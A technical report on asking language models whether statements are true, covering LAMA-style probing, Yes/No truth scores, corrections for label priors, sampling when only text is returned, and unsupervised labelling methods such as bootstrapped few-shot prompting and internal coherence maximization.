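# Asking Language Models What Is True: Prompting Methods and Why the Answers Depend on Wording and Content

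## Asking a language model whether a statement is true

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. In training, it also learns many facts. The simplest way to find out which ones is to give the model a statement and ask whether it is true. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to output facts it has learned. This report covers only elicitation through the prompt, the text that the model receives.

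The statement "Dante was born in Florence" is true, easy to look up, and easy to change into a false one, such as "Dante was born in Rome". Researchers use statements like these to develop methods for asking language models what is true, because they already know the answers. But people usually ask language models about things they cannot check themselves, such as whether two medicines interact or whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, and a wrong answer to these questions reads just like a right one. Researchers hope their methods will still work when nobody knows the answer.

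### Tokens, prompts and examples

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

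Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. To write an answer, the system picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

To ask a language model whether a statement is true, an experimenter writes a prompt whose next word should be the answer, such as "Is it true that Dante was born in Florence? Answer Yes or No:". The experimenter then either takes the word the model outputs or compares the probabilities it assigns to Yes and No. This comparison gives a truth score, which measures how strongly the output favours "true" over "false". To test thousands of statements, the experimenter uses a prompt template, a fixed wording with a slot for each statement, such as "Is it true that [statement]? Answer Yes or No:".

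That template is a zero-shot prompt, because it asks the question without giving any solved examples. A few-shot prompt first shows some examples with their answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, set out these terms and measured the difference. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no example, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same in all three tests, so the gain came from the prompts. Some of the gain may have little to do with facts, since examples also show what form an answer should take. The paper calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person might not see what format the question calls for.

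*How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) includes a case where putting one example before a prompt changed the model's answer. The researchers used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. Given "Rodmarton is a ___", about a village in south-west England, the larger version of BERT ranked "farmer" first, with a probability of 3.9 percent. When the researchers put a sentence about an airport in front, "town" rose to 16.9 percent and "village" to 14.7 percent. With "Nantmor is a village" in front, "village" reached 75.5 percent, but this overstates the model's ability because the example contains the answer word. The airport sentence did not contain the answer, and it still shifted BERT's predictions from occupations to settlements.

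### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, treats a question as the start of a document. Fortune (2022) reported that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the system might well begin writing similar phrases. That is a reasonable continuation, because web pages contain lists of such requests. A base model may likewise follow a question about Dante with a question about Petrarch. Experimenters get round this by writing the prompt so that an answer naturally comes next, for instance by ending it with "Answer:" or by showing examples.

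Instruction-tuned models have been further trained to respond to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

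OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains the gain as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the tuning used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training. If that is right, tuning mostly changes how the model states facts it had already learned. Tuning also affects the answers in other ways. InstructGPT sometimes went along with a false premise in a question, and sometimes hedged when there was a plain answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

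Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer. The probabilities of Yes and No directly after the question are therefore not a good measure of the model's verdict, which depends on that text. The extra text helps even with facts that need no deduction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that such models had stored but could not produce directly. The benefit may depend on the model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test on obscure facts, reports that deliberation improved recall in some frontier models but could suppress the less familiar answer in smaller ones.

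### LAMA and the lower-bound argument

Systematic work on what language models know began with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took facts written as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and wrote one template by hand for each relation, here "[S] was born in [O]". They then filled in the subject, left the object blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing object. On the main part of the test, which covers about 34,000 facts in 41 relations, BERT-base ranked the right word first 31.1 percent of the time and the larger BERT-large 32.3 percent. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent.

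Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates gave higher or lower scores on the same facts, and argued that their own scores were therefore a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge. They compared this to searching a database that stores a relation under one name. A user who searches with another name finds nothing, even though the entry exists.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the bound by finding better prompts. They collected candidate wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, made others by translating a template into German and back, and kept those that scored best on a separate set of facts. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 percent. BERT's first choice was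 Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___" but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "DirectX is created by ___". The largest gain, 60 percentage points, came from replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y". Adolphs and colleagues later explained that the answer key listed nouns such as Christianity, while the old template called for an adjective.

These results led to the common view that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. A wrong answer to one wording does not show that the model lacks the fact. But a lower bound also requires that the right answers come from knowledge, and in 2021 two groups of researchers challenged that assumption.

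Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, blanked out the subject as well as the answer, leaving "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions still correlated strongly with those it made when it had the subject, which suggests that they depended heavily on the prompt's wording. They also found that the best prompt for where a person worked was "x was born in y", which scored 40.3 percent against 11.0 percent for "x used to work in y". The birthplace prompt is a worse question about workplaces, but it scored higher because the cities BERT ranks highest for it happen to match the most common answers in the dataset. On a new dataset in which all answers were equally common, precision with the handwritten prompts fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent.

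Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked how many LAMA facts one could guess from the separate facts that researchers use to tune prompts. A football association, for instance, is probably a member of FIFA, whatever its country. They called a fact easy if a simple word-counting classifier, or a BERT with its learned parameters partly or wholly wiped, could get it right after training on those separate facts alone, and hard otherwise. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent with different prompting methods, including one of their own that tunes the prompt as a string of numbers instead of words.

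| Prompts | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (Petroni and colleagues) | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single wording (Jiang and colleagues) | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Tuned numbers (Zhong and colleagues) | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

On the hard facts, the gain from better wording shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.3. The prompt still matters for getting facts out, but most of the early improvement was on facts that one could guess without BERT's knowledge. The objection is even stronger for yes-or-no questions. A model that answers Yes to everything scores 50 percent on a set in which half the statements are true, and that score is not a lower bound on what it knows.

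### Continuation, answer, confidence and knowledge

The likeliest continuation of a prompt, the answer a model gives, its confidence in that answer and what it knows are easy to confuse, but they can differ. A likely continuation reflects grammar and habits of phrasing as well as facts, as some LAMA results show. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", BERT-large ranked Manila first and the Philippines second, followed by February and December. All four fit the sentence, but the months answer when the show was created, and the experimenters meant to ask where. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the model ranked "dogs" above "dog", which counted as an error in LAMA.

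An answer also doesn't show how close the decision was. BERT-large wrongly gave Rome as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who came from Florence. But it assigned each city a probability of about 17 percent, and Rome's lead was too small to show in the published rounded figures, so it would be odd to describe the model as convinced of its answer.

Confidence is useful to the person asking only if it matches the facts, and the name for this match is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches confidence $p$, the share that are right is also $p$:

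$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80 percent confidence should be right. But a model that assigns 50 percent to every statement in a set where half the statements are true is also perfectly calibrated, and its answers don't help separate the true statements from the false ones. Calibration also does not rule out falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model whose text probabilities meet a calibration condition must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from other facts, and the rate is close to the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

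Later training can make this worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average, which is always better than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the persistence of confident falsehoods largely to such scoring, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right.

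What a model knows is the hardest of the four to determine, because a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and supplied only the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Because a first token also narrows the possible answers, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and that the model had found equally probable. The models continued the correct ones with more confidence, but seldom produced them without help.

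Calderon and colleagues distinguished whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can access it. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it in at least one of two tasks that restore the Wikipedia passage around it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, in two wordings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without intermediate reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four questions.

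The same experiment compared two careful wordings of each question by their overall spread of scores and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. This need not contradict the history of LAMA, because individual answers can change while the spread stays the same. If a model gives Dante's birthplace correctly only with the first wording and Petrarch's only with the second, the spread is the same for both, but a person who asks only about Dante gets a different answer depending on the wording.

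## Turning a zero-shot answer into a truth score

An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities needs only one run per statement to compute a truth score.

### From statement to score

For the statement about Dante, the filled-in template is "Is it true that Dante was born in Florence? Answer Yes or No:". From the probabilities for the next token, the experimenter picks out those of the answer words, the words that count as the model's verdict. Each answer word usually has several spellings. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are different tokens in most vocabularies, and the model divides its probability among them. Only one token can come next, so the probabilities of the variants add up:

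$$P_{\text{Yes}}(s)=\sum_{v\in V_{\text{Yes}}} p(v\mid t(s))$$

Here $s$ is the statement, $t(s)$ is the template with the statement filled in, and $V_{\text{Yes}}$ is the set of spellings of Yes. The sum for No works the same way.

Suppose three spellings of Yes receive 0.30, 0.07 and 0.05, and three spellings of No receive 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02. Pooling gives 0.42 for Yes and 0.18 for No. The remaining 0.40 belongs to tokens such as "Dante" or "The", which would begin a longer answer. Normalising means dividing by the total for the two answer words, so that they sum to one:

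$$q_{\text{Yes}}(s)=\frac{P_{\text{Yes}}(s)}{P_{\text{Yes}}(s)+P_{\text{No}}(s)}$$

This gives Yes 0.70 and No 0.30. The truth score is the difference of the logarithms:

$$T(s)=\log P_{\text{Yes}}(s)-\log P_{\text{No}}(s)$$

With natural logarithms, the score here is about 0.85. A score of zero means the model gives both words the same probability. Normalising does not change the score because the total cancels out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, define the truth score this way, with one positive and one negative token. They use it largely for ranking, such as checking whether correct solutions to maths problems score higher than incorrect ones. Unlike ranking, judging whether an answer is true requires a threshold, which is usually zero.

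Normalising hides how much probability the answer words had in total. Pooled values of 0.007 and 0.003 also give 0.70 and 0.30, but a model with those values would almost never write either word, so the total is worth recording too. The first token can also mislead, since "No" may be the start of "No one knows". If an answer word takes up several tokens, the experimenter has to combine their probabilities. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) averages the tokens' log-probabilities when the answer words are fixed, and sums them when the answers are whole sentences.

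### P(True): judging a proposed answer

People often start with a question rather than a statement. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, turned questions into true-or-false judgements. Their prompt gives the question, a proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", then ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A). This is a normalised truth score that uses letters in place of answer words, so any preference for a letter also affects it.

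Kadavath and colleagues first tested this on ready-made answers, pairing each correct answer from a large collection of multiple-choice questions with a random wrong one. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0 and 100 percent, where it was overconfident. Judging answers the model had generated itself was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. The team suggests that a model's own answers lie near its boundary between valid and invalid, and that it may also be overconfident about them. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at sorting right from wrong when the answers came from smaller models.

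Putting solved examples first in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly improved performance on short answers, but helped less on code and worked maths problems. With both changes, answers with a P(True) above 50 percent were right much more often than the model's answers in general.

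These were base models. A version that the team had further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature is the number that all log-probabilities are divided by before they are normalised again. With two answer words, this divides the truth score by the same number, so raising the temperature lowers the confidence without changing the verdict. At a temperature of 2.5, a Yes at 90 percent becomes a Yes at about 71 percent.

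### Comparing bare sentences

An experimenter can also leave out the question and compare the probability of the statement with that of a false variant:

$$D=\log p(\text{Dante was born in Florence})-\log p(\text{Dante was born in Rome})$$

Comparing the probabilities of a statement and a false variant involves no answer word, so a general preference for Yes cannot distort the result. But the method needs a suitable false variant, and it shows only which of the two sentences is more probable, even if both are false. Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities, because each additional token multiplies the total by another probability below one. Experimenters therefore often divide each sentence's log-probability by its token count, although this can overcorrect.

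A more serious problem is that sentence probability reflects what people write. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) compared 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one standard and one not, on 19 models. For subject-verb agreement, the standard sentence was more probable in 95.1 percent of pairs. For the vocative, the form of a name that standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone, it was more probable in only 15.3 percent. Vocative forms are slightly longer, but dividing by the token count raised the figure only to 32.3 percent, still well below the 50 percent expected by chance. One model with extra training on Ukrainian text reached 95.0 percent on the same length-adjusted measure, so the method can detect the standard form in a model that has learned it. The test concerns grammar, but a widely repeated falsehood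 could score higher than a truth in the same way.

### The label prior

With a Yes-or-No question, the model no longer has to choose between Florence and Rome, but it can still favor Yes or No regardless of what the statement says. This preference is called the label prior. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, trace part of it to how common words are in the training text. When GPT-3 classified texts divided evenly among 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The rest of the prompt, including any examples, also affects the label prior.

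In one test, GPT-3 classified film reviews as Positive or Negative, and it gave most reviews a high probability of Positive. The usual threshold of 50 percent therefore labeled many negative reviews positive. With a threshold of 68 percent, accuracy was 94 percent, because the probabilities separated the two kinds of review well. The experimenters found this threshold using the correct labels. For statements nobody has checked, the label prior has to be estimated another way.

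### Three corrections

Zhao and colleagues estimate the prior by replacing the input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 labelled "N/A" as Positive with a probability of 61.8 percent, where an unbiased model would give 50. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer word by its probability on the empty input:

$$\tilde q(y\mid s)=\frac{p(y\mid t(s))}{p(y\mid t(\text{N/A}))}$$

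The option with the largest result becomes the answer. In practice, they average the probabilities over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. They compare this to zeroing a scale before weighing, and note that it differs from calibration in the statistical sense, which means how well confidence matches accuracy.

For the statement about Dante, the normalised probabilities were Yes 0.7 and No 0.3. Suppose "Is it true that N/A? Answer Yes or No:" gives Yes 0.8 and No 0.2. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for Yes and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for No. After renormalising, Yes has 0.875/2.375, or about 0.37, and No has about 0.63. The answer changes from Yes to No because the statement made Yes less likely than it was with no statement.

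*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar division for a different problem. A model spreads its probability over every possible wording of an answer, so a correct but unusual wording can score lower than a wrong answer with a common name. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". Pooling solves this for a few known spellings, but nobody can list every paraphrase. The same competition can affect Yes and No. If "That's correct" takes probability away from Yes and no equally popular phrase takes it away from No, the truth score is too low.

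Their correction, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, measures how much more probable the question makes an answer:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the full question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short text, usually the end of the prompt, that indicates only what kind of answer is expected. For "The bar closed because", $x_{\text{domain}}$ is "because". A rare wording has a low probability after both texts, so its rarity largely cancels out.

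To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the direction and measured how probable each answer made the question. The scored text is then the same for every option, so different wordings don't compete. In the original direction, changing the answer "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered its log-probability from about −16 to −20, although both explain equally well why a bar closed. In the reversed direction, the question's log-probability was about −12 with either answer. On a full set of such questions, uncorrected probabilities in the reversed direction did roughly as well as corrected ones in the original direction.

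Yang and colleagues pointed out that contextual calibration and the correction by Holtzman and colleagues are the same division with different estimates of the prior. Since one rests on three artificial inputs and the other on one, they proposed averaging over the real inputs instead. They call this calibration by marginalization:

$$\tilde q(y\mid s)=\frac{p(y\mid t(s))}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}p(y\mid t(s'))}$$

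Here $S$ is the whole set of statements. The method needs no correct labels, and it needs no extra runs of the model because the experimenter has already computed every probability in the sum. If the average probabilities over the set are 0.6 for Yes and 0.4 for No, the adjusted probability of Yes for the statement about Dante is about 0.61. The same raw answer became a No when the prior came from the empty input, so the verdict can depend on how one estimates the prior.

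### When the correction helps and when it adds error

With two answer words and one template, each of these corrections subtracts the same constant from every truth score:

$$T'(s)=T(s)-T_0,\qquad T_0=\log\frac{p_0(\text{Yes})}{p_0(\text{No})}$$

where $p_0$ is the estimated prior. In the example with the empty input, $T_0$ is about 1.39 and the score falls from 0.85 to −0.54. Subtracting a constant cannot change which of two statements ranks higher. An experimenter who only wants to rank statements therefore gains nothing from the correction. It matters for verdicts, and for comparing scores from different templates.

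Dividing by the prior is justified under two conditions. The estimated prior must match the model's preference when it reads a real statement, and true and false statements must be about equally common. If most of the statements are true, a lean towards Yes is reasonable. An experimenter who knows the share $b$ of true statements can account for this by adding $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$ to the corrected score. With $b=0.8$, this adds back the 1.39 that the empty-input correction removed, and the answer returns to Yes at 0.7.

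Calibration by marginalization is especially vulnerable to an uneven mix of true and false statements, because it can treat correct agreement as bias. Suppose a model gives Yes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to three true statements. The averages are 0.90 for Yes and 0.10 for No. Dividing each probability by the average for that answer, then rescaling each pair to sum to 1, leaves the first statement as a Yes, puts the second at exactly 0.5 and turns the third into a No at about 0.61. Yang and colleagues left strongly unbalanced datasets out of their main comparison and report that extreme imbalance limits the method. Canavan and colleagues expect such imbalance in practice, for example when someone looks for malicious code among mostly harmless programs.

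Empty inputs can fail because a model may still treat them as content. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested a model on whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question were "N/A", the model leaned towards saying yes, probably because the two texts were identical. Dividing by that result introduced a new bias. Similarly, a model might lean towards No on "Is it true that N/A?" only because the question is strange. Batch Calibration also estimates the prior from real inputs, but it subtracts the average score instead of dividing by it, and can update the average as more inputs arrive.

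The measured benefits vary widely. Zhao and colleagues tried nine single or combined empty inputs on film reviews, and all of them raised accuracy from the uncorrected 66.5 percent, to between 69.1 percent (with "the") and 79.4 percent (with "the man."). For the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration without examples raised accuracy on LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, from 23.5 to 30.1 percent. Yang and colleagues tried 100 zero-shot prompts on each of 13 datasets and found much less benefit from contextual calibration, which made more than half of the prompts worse in seven datasets. Calibration by marginalization improved more than half of the prompts in all 13. Some of the difference between the two studies may arise because Zhao and colleagues used one fixed format per dataset in their main tests, many of which included examples.

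Such corrections help most on tasks with many possible answers, but a true-or-false judgment has only two. With the largest GPT-3, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues raised accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it raised accuracy only from 62.5 to 64.0 percent, and with the 2.7-billion-parameter version it lowered accuracy from 58.5 to 53.5 percent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2 percent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the poor BoolQ results to questions that were too hard for the models. If a model's answer probabilities barely differ between true and false statements, no correction can produce good verdicts.

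A strong prior can also be useful information. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, 2026) describes a system that looks up extra documents only when a classification seems risky. The system multiplies the first token's uncertainty by $(1-P_{\text{prior}}(y))^2$, so the same uncertainty counts as less risky when the chosen label is common. Dividing by the prior has the opposite effect and counts against a common label. Which is better depends on whether the label is common because it is often right or only because the word is frequent.

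### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

A truth score from a Yes-or-No question measures how the model responds to a question about a sentence, not the probability it assigns to the sentence as text. Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether these two kinds of measurement agree in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They used six models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences.

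Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's word probabilities directly with prompting it for a judgement. For "The archer released the", the direct method compares the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. The prompted method asks which of the two is more likely to come next, then compares their probabilities after that question. The direct method nearly always did better. Prompted judgements of grammar improved when the model saw both sentences together instead of one at a time. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They did not test chat models or prompts that included examples.

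Later tests that included larger models gave different results. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters judged grammar better by direct probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they often disagreed on individual sentence pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

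They also tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The answers did not. Asking therefore seems to draw at least partly on something else the model has learned, rather than being a noisier way of reading the same probabilities.

Two 2026 studies disagree about whether direct probability or prompting gives higher accuracy. In the Ukrainian study, direct probability had higher average accuracy on five of six kinds of sentence pair. However, ten of the 19 models chose the same option letter for more than 95 percent of pairs, regardless of which sentence it labelled, so their prompted answers contained almost no information about grammar. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' result for smaller models. *Evaluating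 Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting gave higher accuracy for nearly all models on scalar inferences, such as understanding "some" to mean "not all". But the study measured accuracy as the share of TRUE responses, and a label prior in favour of TRUE would raise that share even if the models understood the inferences no better.

Sometimes the experimenter can only get an answer by asking the model. In a sentence where "he" could refer to John or to Bill, the probability of "he" is the same number under both readings, as *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out, so the experimenter has to ask which man is meant. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a grammar test in 101 languages, says the best way to test instruction-tuned models on sentence pairs is still debated. All of these comparisons concern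 language and plausibility. They suggest that the two methods will sometimes disagree about facts too, but they don't show which is more often right.

### When an interface returns only text

Many commercial systems do not show their probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without probabilities, a single run gives a verdict but no score. A user can ask the model to state its confidence in words, but the reply is another answer, not a measurement of the first one.

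Repeated sampling recovers an approximate score. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share of correct ones as an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. The same procedure works for Yes and No. If 21 of 30 runs end in Yes, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{30}}\approx 0.08$$

We can estimate a truth score from $k$ Yes answers and $m$ No answers as $\log\frac{k+0.5}{m+0.5}$. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score finite when all the answers agree. Here the score is about 0.82, close to the exact 0.85. But 30 runs cannot reliably distinguish a 99 percent preference from a 99.9 percent one, since both will usually produce 30 identical answers.

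A score based on sampled answers depends on the temperature, so the user has to know it and keep it fixed. At temperature 0.5, a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.7 will answer Yes about 84 percent of the time, and under greedy decoding it will always answer Yes. The user can still correct for the label prior by sampling answers to an empty input or by averaging the shares over many statements. Comparing bare sentences is impractical with sampling, because the model may never write either one. Sampling also suits reasoning models, because each run includes their intermediate text.

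## Prompts with examples, rewritten questions and explanation trees

A single Yes-or-No question gives the model little indication of what kind of judgement the experimenter wants. Researchers have tried to get better answers by adding examples before the question, asking it in several versions, or adding explanations for and against the statement. Most of these methods can be used without knowing the correct answers for the statements being tested.

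### Examples with random labels

In a few-shot prompt for true-or-false questions, each example is a statement followed by the label True or False. A model might learn from the examples which statements count as true, or only that it should answer with one of these two words. To find out which, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. In nearly all cases, random labels lowered performance by no more than 5 points compared with correct ones.

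Other changes lowered performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Examples with only texts or only labels helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the possible answers, the kind of text and the format, and that the model has already learned in training which answers go with which texts.

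But random labels are a weak test, because on a two-way question about half of them are right. Making every label wrong is a stronger test, because the examples then consistently contradict the model's training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used such prompts, with 16 examples per label. Measured against the correct labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it mostly followed the examples. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, while that of its instruction-tuned versions did not drop below chance.

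Small models have since become easier to mislead, though not so easily that they reverse their answers. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, eight examples with flipped labels. Its accuracy on two sets of film reviews fell from above 90 percent to about 48 percent, roughly chance. A consistent mistake in the examples can therefore change a model's answers, even if scattered mistakes may do little harm.

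### The model's own answers as examples

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting uses the model's own answers as examples when nobody knows the correct labels. The model first labels a random batch of statements zero-shot. The experimenter then picks some of these labeled statements, half labeled True and half False, and puts them in front of a new batch. The model's answers to the new batch become the examples for the next round.

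Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested this on Llama 3.1 base models, using prompts with zero, eight and 128 examples. Their main datasets were GSM8K, where the model judges solutions to school maths problems; TruthfulQA, where it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions; and Alpaca, where it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

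On Alpaca, prompts with a single randomly labeled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels, so bootstrapping had little room to improve the results. On GSM8K, prompts with random labels scored about 61 percent and those with correct labels about 68. Bootstrapping closed part of this gap, but only after two rounds, whereas on TruthfulQA every round helped.

Bootstrapping can work because the model's first answers are right more often than random labels. If only a few unrelated answers are wrong, the other examples can outweigh them in the next round. But when the model wrongly accepts every statement of a certain kind, the examples reinforce that mistake. Drawing equal numbers of True and False answers is also risky when a batch has very few false statements, because many of the examples labelled False will be true.

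### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed choosing the labels as a set. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It gives each labelled set $D$ a score:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}$$

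Here $x_i$ is a statement and $y_i$ its label. The first sum, the mutual predictability, adds up the log-probability the model gives each statement's label when the prompt contains all the other statements with their labels. The second sum counts contradictions, with $c_{ij}=1$ if the labels of statements $i$ and $j$ cannot both be right and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$, initially 50, sets the balance between the two sums.

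Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The statements in each pair need opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. Both score poorly because the labels of one pair don't help to predict those of the other. The remaining two sets, which favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, are consistent. ICM selects the one for honesty because the model assigns it a higher probability.

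Two thousand statements have $2^{2000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM therefore starts with about eight statements, labels them at random, repairs any contradictions, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a statement, preferably one that a consistency rule connects to statements already in the set. It may already have a label, so the search can correct early mistakes.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable with the rest of the set as examples.
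3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two statements and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

Keeping some bad changes early on helps the search leave a poor arrangement. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

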